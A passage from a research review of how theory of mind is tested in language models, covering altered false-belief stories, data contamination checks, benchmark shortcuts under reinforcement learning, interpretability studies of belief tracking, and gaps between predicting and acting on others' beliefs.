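Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such errors besides a poor grasp of belief. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprising ending even when the story gives no reason for one, as when John sees the cat and knows where it is. Chat models also learn to treat what a user writes as relevant, so a model may treat a label mentioned in a story as important even when Sam can't read it.

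### Whether a missing inference excuses the failure

Gandhi and colleagues, who made BigToM, replied to the results on transparency in a footnote. In their view, the model's mistake is about perception, not minds, because it does not account for people being able to see through transparent things and so never reaches the step of inferring what someone knows from what they see. They reported that GPT-4 made fewer errors when they added one line saying that the character could see through the transparent object.

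Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by adding one inference at a time. They used 14 stories in which a woman finds a transparent container with the wrong label, is delighted, and "loves eating" one of two foods. Each model answered each version of each story 20 times, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
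|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and "visualizes" what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |

Saying that anyone could see inside made no difference. This counts against the reply but doesn't refute it, because Gandhi and colleagues' line mentioned the character and they used an earlier version of GPT-4. But the addition that corrected GPT-4's answers said that the woman recognised the contents. The last two rows show that the answers did not improve just because the story was longer or mentioned her mind.

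The excuse therefore explains less of GPT-4's failure than it first seems to. Once the story states that a character recognises what is in a container, it has given the character's mental state, and little remains to be inferred. GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at something knows what it is, and BigToM treats this step from perception to belief as part of theory of mind. A person who knew that glass was transparent, but didn't expect others to know what they saw through it, would have trouble understanding minds.

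Pi and colleagues are still right that the failure is narrower than Ullman's title suggests. GPT-4's zeros came from the two alterations that depend on what a character can see, and it did fairly well when the character learned the truth by phone. They also point out that their repaired stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones GPT-4 had failed, so it can't have been relying only on resemblance.

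*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* includes a control study in which GPT models did poorly on Ullman's alterations, but the 757 human participants also failed half of them. The researchers could not tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked physical facts such as transparency. This result weakens the argument that anybody with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. Models and people may still fail for different reasons, since people answering questions online may skim. A tester should try an altered scenario on attentive adults first, and rewrite it if many of them get it wrong.

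### New alterations for reasoning models

Later models may have trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles for their January 2026 study. In one story, Jake finds a shoe box full of toys, and in another, Adu leaves a flower in a room and Lin moves it. Each story had two questions, and full marks required both the right answer and sound reasoning. The table gives each model's average over the two questions, where 1 is full marks. It leaves out the question about the character who moves the object, for which de Haan and colleagues report no scores.

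| Alteration | Claude, reasoning | Claude, direct | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Trusted informant, shoe box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Own label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Transparent containers, flower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
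| Flower in plain view | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trusted informant, flower | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models solved most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed. Claude got full marks on five of the seven when it reasoned first, but lost points on four of those five when it answered directly. Nearly every model still failed the two alterations on which GPT-4 had scored zero in 2023.

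In the plain-view story, a room contains a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu "takes the flower and puts it ...", then goes to school. Lin moves the flower onto the suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. Adu then "comes back from school and enters the room". The story ends, "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model must say where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The reference answer is the suitcase.

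The answer is open to dispute, though most readers would probably agree with it because a flower on top of a suitcase is easy to see. In Ullman's version, John looked around the room, but this version has no equivalent line. As Adu comes through the door, before he notices anything, he still believes the flower is on the chest. Asking where he "will look for" it also implies that he hasn't seen it yet, since people don't search for something they can already see. The closing sentence, which comes from the original false-belief story, supports the same reading. Adding "He looks at the chest and the suitcase" would remove the ambiguity without stating what he believes.

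Claude's summary of its reasoning mentions none of this. It lists the events, notes that Adu doesn't know about the move, calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that he will look on the chest. A model could defend that answer by saying that Adu hasn't looked around yet, but Claude appears to have recognized the type of story and applied the usual solution, although the summary may leave out some of what it considered. So the zeros in the table are weak evidence that the models got Adu's belief wrong, but the summary is better evidence of surface matching in at least one of them.

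De Haan and colleagues think instead that these two alterations are trivial only for someone who can picture the room, and that a model working from text needs many steps to work out what Adu sees. The see-through shoe box is a problem for this view, because it also has to be pictured and most of the models solved it. However, the shoe-box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while the flower stories leave the reader to infer what is visible. This difference fits Pi and colleagues' finding that models do better when the story spells out what someone perceives.

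More reasoning can also strengthen the habit. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores on a reworded version of ToMi. When OpenAI's o3-mini moved from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, as if the model had come to treat nearly every story as a false-belief story. OpenAI's o1 was the exception, with its score on true-belief questions rising from 37% to 49%.

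### Checking for data contamination

Data contamination usually makes a test too easy. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data likely included earlier theory-of-mind test sets, and models that pass the standard second-order Sally-Anne story sometimes fail reworded versions. Testers can look for contamination in several ways, but each can miss some of it.

| Check | What the tester does | What it can miss |
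|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Searches the training data for runs of words from the test | Reworded copies |
| Free generation | Names a test set and asks the model to write an item from it | Items that shaped the model but that it can't recite |
| Reconstruction | Gives the first sentence of an item and asks for the next | The same |
| Hidden items | Compares scores on public items and unpublished ones | Familiarity with the general plot |
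| Rewording | Compares scores on original and reworded items | Nothing obvious, but rewording may make an item harder |

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it tested GPT-3, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of reworded common-sense questions. But this search requires the full training data, which outsiders have only for a few open models.

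Free generation and reconstruction checks work on any model. *XToM* (2025), a multilingual test, used 100 trials for free generation and 100 stories for reconstruction. *MuSeToM* (2026), which builds new items out of BigToM and OpenToM stories, applied both checks in November 2026 and found no direct contamination in the stories it sampled. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a model may have learned how a story like Sally-Anne ends even if it can't reproduce the exact words.

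Shapira and colleagues had access to the secret part of SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about the same on it as on the public part. The researchers called this result inconclusive, since the models could have trained on similar examples. They also mention that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection that includes one of their six theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 scored 43% on that test, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%, so exposure to a test evidently doesn't guarantee a good score.

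Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied three checks to MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A search for matching text marked 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated. Replacing direct references with indirect ones lowered six models' scores by seven points on average. A probe of whether the models could reproduce parts of the questions flagged 72.5%. DeepSeek R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of the questions but recalled none exactly, so a check for exact recall alone would have found no contamination in that model.

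Altered scenarios have an advantage over all of these checks because contamination by the familiar story lowers the score. A model that has memorised the Sally-Anne story will get the altered version wrong. This advantage lasts only until the altered scenarios enter the training data. Ullman foresaw this and chose not to publish a program that generates variations, because developers could train on its output. He added that his own paper had probably caused the same problem on a small scale. De Haan and colleagues' results suggest that this contamination has been limited so far, because models that had memorised Ullman's list should have solved the plain-view and transparent-container stories along with the rest.

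### What reinforcement learning on these tests teaches

Training a model on theory-of-mind questions is a kind of deliberate contamination that shows what a model can learn from a test. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model received one point for each correct answer and a tenth of a point for putting its reasoning in the required format. They trained it on combinations of HI-TOM, FANToM's conversations and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each.

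Training sharply raised scores on the tasks the model had practised. Accuracy on FANToM's two-option questions rose from 27% to 91.5%. But when questions about the same kind of conversation asked the model to list who knew something, the highest-scoring trained version got 45.9%, against 43% without training. On OpenToM, which no version had trained on, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained version scored 59.2%. Training on ExploreToM alone cut the FANToM score to 14.5%.

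The clearest sign of a shortcut came from HI-TOM after training on first- to third-order questions. The untrained model in this table reasoned step by step.

| Order of belief | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

Fourth-order beliefs became the easiest for the model, even though it had never been trained on them and they would be the hardest for anyone who worked through the nested beliefs.

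Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a rule that would produce this pattern. In HI-TOM, the correct answer is nearly always the object's location when the outermost character in the question left the room, whatever the other characters saw. The rule of choosing that location scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions.

They found it with an audit that other testers could copy. A language model reads a sample of questions and proposes shortcuts, and the researchers write each one as a program and run it on other questions from the same set. A shortcut counts if it beats both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measure how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predict the correct option. Four of the eight sets they audited had shortcuts: HI-TOM, ToMi, FANToM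 and ExploreToM. OpenToM, MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, passed.

Passing the audit means only that it detected no shortcuts. MuMA-ToM passed, although some of its wrong options make no sense. Zhong and colleagues also stress that a dataset with shortcuts may still be usable for testing, and that they object to training on it.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM raised its score there from 62% to about 95% but lowered its score on HI-TOM from 43.6% to about 35%. This happened with both reinforcement learning and supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers. Sclar and colleagues, who used a different model and far more questions, had found that supervised training on ExploreToM nearly doubled HI-TOM scores, so training on ExploreToM doesn't always harm performance elsewhere.

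Zhong and colleagues then trained the same model on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts. They also tested it on two other sets and on OpenToM stories with small edits (such as "like" to "dislike") that reversed the correct answer.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | Altered OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 46.0% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised | 83.1% | 66.0% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
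| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The drop on altered stories understates how often a model fails to change its answer, because it may get some altered stories right after getting the originals wrong. If a model gets a share *a* of the originals right and a share *c* of the altered versions, it must get at least *a* + *c* − 1 of the pairs right in both forms. Of the originals it solved, it therefore also solved at least

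(*a* + *c* − 1) / *a*

in altered form. For reinforcement learning this is (0.891 + 0.812 − 1) / 0.891, or about 79%. For supervised training it is about 59%.

Reinforcement learning on OpenToM therefore taught the model something that still worked when the facts of a story changed, whereas Sarangi and Salam's training on other sets had shown no sign of this. It is less certain how well the learning carries over to other tests. The model gained nine points on ExploreToM, where the audit had found shortcuts, but only three on ToMATO. Writing out reasoning seems to matter, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, below supervised training. Zhong and colleagues read the remaining mistakes on the altered stories and found that most came from edits that had left the correct answer ambiguous.

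## Looking inside models for how they reach the answer

Two systems can give the same answers to every story in a test but compute them differently. One might keep a record of what each character has seen, while the other checks only whether the character was away when something moved. Testers can tell the two apart with a story on which their answers differ, but only if someone has thought of the shortcut. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the internal activity that leads to an answer, change it, and see whether the answer changes.

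Much of this work concerns attention heads, which are components within each layer of a model. For each piece of text, a head gives every earlier piece an attention weight and copies information forward, mostly from the pieces with the most weight. If a model answers "drawer", some heads probably copied that word from the story to the end of the text. Researchers try to find out why those heads copied "drawer" and not "cabinet".

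### Reading, pushing and swapping activity

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a belief from a model's activity. To build one for the office story, a researcher gives the model many such stories, each followed by a statement such as "The folder is in the drawer", and records the activity at the end as a list of numbers, x. The researcher labels each statement as true or false according to Ravi's belief, then fits weights w and a constant b so that

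p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

comes as close as possible to the labels. If the probe also works on new stories, the activity contains information about what Ravi believes.

That doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe trained on the model's activity at a colour word could classify with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of that activity that controlled the model's answers did not encode this difference.

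Steering tests whether a model uses information it holds. Researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activity while it runs, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with "thinks". If the answers change, that kind of activity can affect them, but a strong enough push in almost any direction can change an answer. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), by Steele, Wen and Han, a hand-built direction switched a model's answer from an object's real colour to its colour in a painting 48% of the time. Twenty random directions of the same strength did so between 16% and 58% of the time, so the result was no evidence that the hand-built direction had a special effect.

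The third method copies activity between matched stories. The researcher runs the model on one story, then copies its activity at one spot into the same spot during a run on the other. If the answer changes as predicted, the copied activity carried something the answer depends on. What that could be depends on how the stories differ. If Ravi sees the move in one story and misses it in the other, the correct answers differ too, so the copied activity might have carried only the word "cabinet" and not Ravi's belief.

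### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained a probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B. They used BigToM stories, such as one in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. They paired each story with a statement, in Noor's case about the milk, and labelled it according to what the character believes and what an all-knowing reader believes. Probes on many heads could recover the reader's view. For the character's view, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

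Whether Noor would accept a statement depends on both whether it is true and whether she saw the swap. The stories state whether she saw it, but detecting the word "not" there would not be enough for a probe to succeed. If the activity held the two facts only separately, a probe of this kind could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that these heads had already combined them.

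Zhu and colleagues then trained a second probe to recover both views at once and used it to find a direction for "true for Noor, false for the reader". The table gives the percentage of belief questions that two models answered correctly with and without steering in that direction.

| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
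| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, direction from the probe | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, direction from the probe | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral's false-belief score doubled, and it got nearly twice as many stories right in both versions. DeepSeek's false-belief score also rose, but its score for getting both versions right hardly changed, so steering mostly biased it toward the false-belief answer. Zhu and colleagues also applied Mistral's direction to questions about what a character would do, where the model's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40%.

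Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families. Pythia's developers published its training text, which doesn't contain BigToM. Probes could recover the reader's view from the first layers, but the character's only from the middle ones. The probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with extra training as assistants. A probe with thousands of weights can succeed by fitting accidents in the data, so Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. Those did no better than chance, which is good evidence that the original probes had detected a real pattern. But the original probes' accuracy could fall even when changes to the prompt didn't affect its meaning.

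### How a model links character, object and contents

Probes show that a belief is readable somewhere in the model, but not how the model arrived at it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps by swapping internal activity between runs of the model. In their stories, two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In some stories, neither knows what the other did. Others state who can see whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. The model is instructed to answer "unknown" when a character has no way of knowing.

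| Question | Neither sees the other | Bob sees Carla, but she doesn't see him |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob believe the jar contains? | Beer | Beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | Unknown | Coffee |
| What does Carla believe the jar contains? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | Coffee | Coffee |

When neither character sees the other, Llama-3-70B finds the answer in four steps:

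1. It tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the jar and beer are each "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second".
2. It copies the tags for the character and the object to the word for the drink, which links the three.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it brings their tags to the end of the text and finds the drink with matching tags. It retrieves only the drink's own tag, "second".
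4. It uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The best evidence for lookbacks comes from copying the model's activity from one story into another. In the first story, the question is about Carla's cup, and the answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla's cup comes first and the answer is tea. If the researchers copy the activity at the end of the second story into the first after layer 56, the model answers "tea", because the copied activity already contains the word itself. If they copy it between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", as the lookback account predicts. Beer is the wrong answer for both stories, but it is the first drink in the first story, so the result makes sense only if the activity at that stage means "the first drink". General disruption or a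 carried-over word would be unlikely to produce this result consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

The model uses another lookback for the sentence about who can see whom. Suppose Bob can't see Carla, so the correct answer about the cup is "unknown". Copying in the model's activity from a story where he can see her changes the answer to coffee. Up to layer 23, copying the activity at the sentence about seeing is enough, while after layer 31 it is enough to copy the activity at the question and answer. Between those layers, the change requires both. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model links the two parts of the text at that stage and brings forward something about the person observed, but because the stories had only two characters, they could not establish exactly what.

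All 80 pairs came from stories that the model answered correctly, so the study explains only how it succeeds, not why it sometimes fails. In these restaurant stories, a character who misses an action also doesn't know about it but holds no false belief. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs. Order tags are not specific to belief, since earlier researchers had found them in models that were only matching objects to their properties.

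### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues directly tested whether a model handles false beliefs using more general mechanisms. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. They gave it three tasks in which something records a fact, the fact changes, and the model is asked about the record.

| Task | Record out of date | Record up to date | Question |
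|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice watches Bob move the truck, and then drives away | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it | The photographer takes it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | b = a.copy(), and then one item in list a changes | b = a, and then the same item changes | What is that item in b? |

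In Python, the first command makes a separate copy of the list, which keeps the old item. The second only gives the same list another name, so b shows the new item.

Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of one head at a time between matched prompts. Some pairs differed only in whether the record was out of date. In one prompt, for example, Alice misses a move away from Elm Avenue, and in the other she watches a move to Elm Avenue, so the answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head carries the information that her belief is outdated, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, which is correct for neither. Other pairs differed only in the answer, and a third kind differed in both. The score for each head was the change in the log odds:

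score = log odds after the swap − log odds before it,

where the log odds compare the predicted answer with the prompt's correct one.

Attention heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the record was out of date, while a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 responded to which answer was correct. When prompts differed in both respects, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its actual score with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. The model therefore seems to detect first that Alice's belief no longer matches the world, and then to retrieve the answer in a largely separate step.

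The heads that detected outdated beliefs were mostly the ones that detected outdated photographs and copied lists. Across the 1,920 heads, scores correlated at 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. Most heads have almost no effect in any task, so a few strong ones could account for much of these correlations. In a more demanding test, Sahin and colleagues took 22 heads that detected outdated beliefs, worked out a steering direction for each from one task, and applied it in another. The table gives the effect on the answer's log odds as a percentage of the effect of the direction worked out from that second task itself.

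| Prompts | Direction from belief | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

Directions from photographs changed belief answers slightly more than those from belief stories, and even those from Python lists had three-quarters of the effect. Reversing a direction reversed its effect on belief answers, and giving each head another head's direction had almost no effect. Directions transferred much more weakly to code, so the tasks share a signal but don't use it in exactly the same way.

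### From the signal to the answer

Sahin and colleagues also examined how the signal affects the heads that retrieve the answer. In false-belief stories, 26 of these heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old place and 3.5% to the current one, with the rest going to other text. Removing the difference between false and true belief from the activity just before these heads made them attend more to the current place than the old one. Adding that difference to true-belief stories shifted their attention toward the old place.

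The final answers changed much less. The researchers used a push four times the average difference between the two conditions. Adding it to true-belief stories cut accuracy from 93% to 64%, while adding a random direction cut it to 86%. Subtracting it from false-belief stories cut accuracy only from 97% to 94%, about the same as a random direction. To measure attention's role, they left the push in place but restored what the answer heads were searching for. This undid 58% of the shift in log odds in true-belief stories but only 21% in false-belief ones. The signal therefore affects the answer partly through attention, but must also act in other ways.

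The signal might instead reflect position in the text. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated place always comes first, so heads that appear to detect an outdated record might only be marking "first place" or "second place". Code made it possible to vary the item's position separately. The heads' activity then matched the distinction between a copied list and a renamed one (correlation 0.85) far better than it matched any measure of position (at most 0.21). In a second, more varied set of programs, position was the better match. But when Sahin and colleagues kept the position of the correct answer fixed, swapping these heads still moved the answer in the predicted direction, so position is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

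### The false-photograph control in models and brains

Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph test for children in 1990. The photograph shows where a truck was before it moved, so it is out of date rather than false. The test-taker must still set aside the truck's current location, as in a false-belief test, but does not have to reason about anyone's mind.

In people, a region of the cortex where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet responds much more to false beliefs than to the same content in outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that humans have a system dedicated to thinking about minds, although some have asked whether the comparison really measures working memory. Activity in this region also reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. In Qwen, the first group of heads shows nearly the opposite pattern,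 since its activity reflects whether a record is out of date but carries little information about the answer. However, brain scans measure how strongly a region responds, while head swaps test whether a component changes the answer.

The results count against memorised stories as the main explanation, because a model that had only learned how Sally-Anne stories end would not be expected to use the same heads for Python lists. They also count against a mechanism special to minds, at least for this part of the process, though whether a general mechanism can count as theory of mind is a separate question. Sahin and colleagues add that the model may have belief-specific parts they did not find, and that a very abstract template could still explain its success on such regular stories.

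The two July 2026 studies by Steele and colleagues support the general account. In their stories about Anna's cup, they located one part of the model's activity that holds a colour. A second part, at the question, determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one. Copying the second part from a story about another object made the model switch between the cup's two colours every time and never produced the other object's colour. When they removed the second part from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about belief fell from 96% to zero, so the model normally relies on it.

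In their companion study, Steele and colleagues found that models use one mechanism of this kind for beliefs, paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. They trained a program to find the activity that controlled answers about one of these, then tested whether it also controlled answers about the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random activity and 1 is full control, it scored between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models of about three billion parameters, and belief did not stand out from the rest.

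These studies show more clearly what happens after the model has determined whether a character's belief is out of date than how it determines this. The tasks differ most in that earlier step. For Alice, the model has to work out what she saw, while for a photograph it needs only the order of events, and for code, the difference between two commands. If anything in these models is specific to minds, this step is a likely place to find it. Steele and colleagues showed that the step matters, because changing which of two painters a character had seen changed her reported belief in 99% of cases, but they did not locate the activity responsible. The sight lookback in Llama comes closest to explaining how this step works.

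The evidence also comes from simple cases. Sahin and colleagues used three story plots, each with a single change and a question about a first-order belief. They repeated the head swaps for belief and photographs on a second model, Gemma-2-27B, and got similar results, but they tested steering only on Qwen. They did not test intentions, second-order beliefs or the tangled stories that ExploreToM generates. Both models are small and answered immediately. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before answering, spreading the computation over much more text, and companies don't release the parameters of the leading reasoning models.

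### How the ability develops during training

Testing a model at earlier stages of its training can also help show how it reaches its answers. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave Trott's 192 passages to versions of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved during training. This evidence is behavioural, but it can show whether the skills an ability is thought to depend on appear before the ability itself.

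Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. They were trained on about ten times as much text as the Pythia models, so a large model and a large amount of training text both seem necessary. Even these two models beat chance on false-belief passages only when the last sentence contained "thinks". Later training as an assistant helped the 13-billion-parameter model most on the false-belief passages without that word.

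Rivière and colleagues also asked plain factual questions about the same passages. The 13-billion model learned to report where the object was at the start and at the end before it could handle beliefs, as one would expect if it uses facts to work out beliefs. But some of its mistakes don't fit that explanation. It could say who had moved the object to its final place, yet when the sentence said that this character "thinks" the object is somewhere, it favoured the original place, even though the mover must know where the object is. The error grew when the other character had missed the move, as if the model had attributed that character's ignorance to the mover. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat in 2023. The 13-billion model also could not reliably say who had put the object in its original place, although it tracked that character's false belief best.

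Models seem to report a belief much more easily when the text states it outright. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system, run by language models, that studied this in Pythia-1B. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy about such beliefs from 86% to 34%. Switching off three others cut accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about beliefs to 100%. During training, the model learned to report the other person's belief before it learned to give the facts despite that belief. The first head may only copy what the text attributes to James, which would not require understanding belief. Pythia models could do that and still perform at chance when they had to work out a belief from an unseen move.

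## Testing whether attributed beliefs guide prediction and action

If Mei knows that Ravi still thinks the folder is in the drawer, she can tell him where it is, or keep quiet if she is hiding it. A model could correctly answer that Ravi will look in the drawer but fail to tell him where the folder is when put in Mei's place. In most false-belief tests, the model only reads about other people and answers questions. More recently, researchers have tested whether models use the beliefs they attribute, either by comparing a model's answers with one another or by making the model one of the characters.

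### Predicting a player and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. They argue that most tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind. A person who predicts what someone will do normally acts on the prediction, so psychologists can usually take the functional kind for granted, but Riemer and colleagues think testers can't assume this of a language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mismatch between prediction and action a "knowing-doing gap".

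Their main example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the number of points a player misses out on:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the number of points the player scored in round t, and r*ₜ is the number the best possible player would have scored. A player who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0. A player who picks the three moves equally often averages 0 points a round and so has a regret of 1 per round.

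The third column of the table gives the regret a player would have had by always choosing the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B, a reasoning model | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

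Llama 2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but chose its own moves as if it had made no prediction. The DeepSeek model played almost perfectly but often predicted its partner's moves wrongly. These models are all old, but together the results are good evidence that neither ability guarantees the other.

The size of the gap also depends on how the tester gets the prediction. Mixtral's predictions were right 96.7% of the time when it only had to continue a record of the game, but continuing a long run of "rock" doesn't require thinking about the other player. When it had to reason step by step, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than chance, and it played better than it could have by relying on those predictions.

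Some of the bad play came from difficulty in choosing a response, not from poor prediction. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do, it still had a regret of 0.24 per round, three times that of a program that had to learn its partner's behaviour by playing. Stressing in the prompt that the model should maximise its reward reduced its regret to 0.15.

Riemer and colleagues accept the objection that some users want only predictions and will make the decisions themselves, but reply that people also decide how much freedom to give a system, and that good predictions are a poor guide to how well it will act. A different objection is that their games hardly involve minds, since the simple program did about as well as the best language model by learning which moves were rewarded. This doesn't trouble Riemer and colleagues, who define the ability by the problem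 it solves and not by how a system solves it. But it means that low regret in such a game is not evidence that a model attributes beliefs to anyone.

### The mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar gap in everyday situations where someone lacks a piece of information. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

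1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the crisps are mouldy? (No)
2. Will she pay for them or report the mould? (Pay)
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

The set has 1,147 such stories, each two sentences long. Language models wrote them, and three people approved every one. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model must infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%. A later version of the study added GPT-5 to the comparison.

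| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the person didn't know, but it correctly predicted what the person would do in only 64% of stories and correctly judged that behaviour in only 40%. GPT-4o judged the behaviour correctly in 15.3% of stories, far below chance, apparently because it judged the person by what the reader knows.

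GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows how this can happen. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control, but nothing in the story gives the neighbour reason to suspect a snake.

Gu and colleagues then added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt for the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for behaviour and from 25% to 84% for judgment. GPT-4o's rose from 50% to 83% for behaviour but only from 15% to 42% for judgment. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, and none of the three models tested this way scored above 40% for judgment. Claude could evidently use information about the character's awareness, but often didn't without the reminder.

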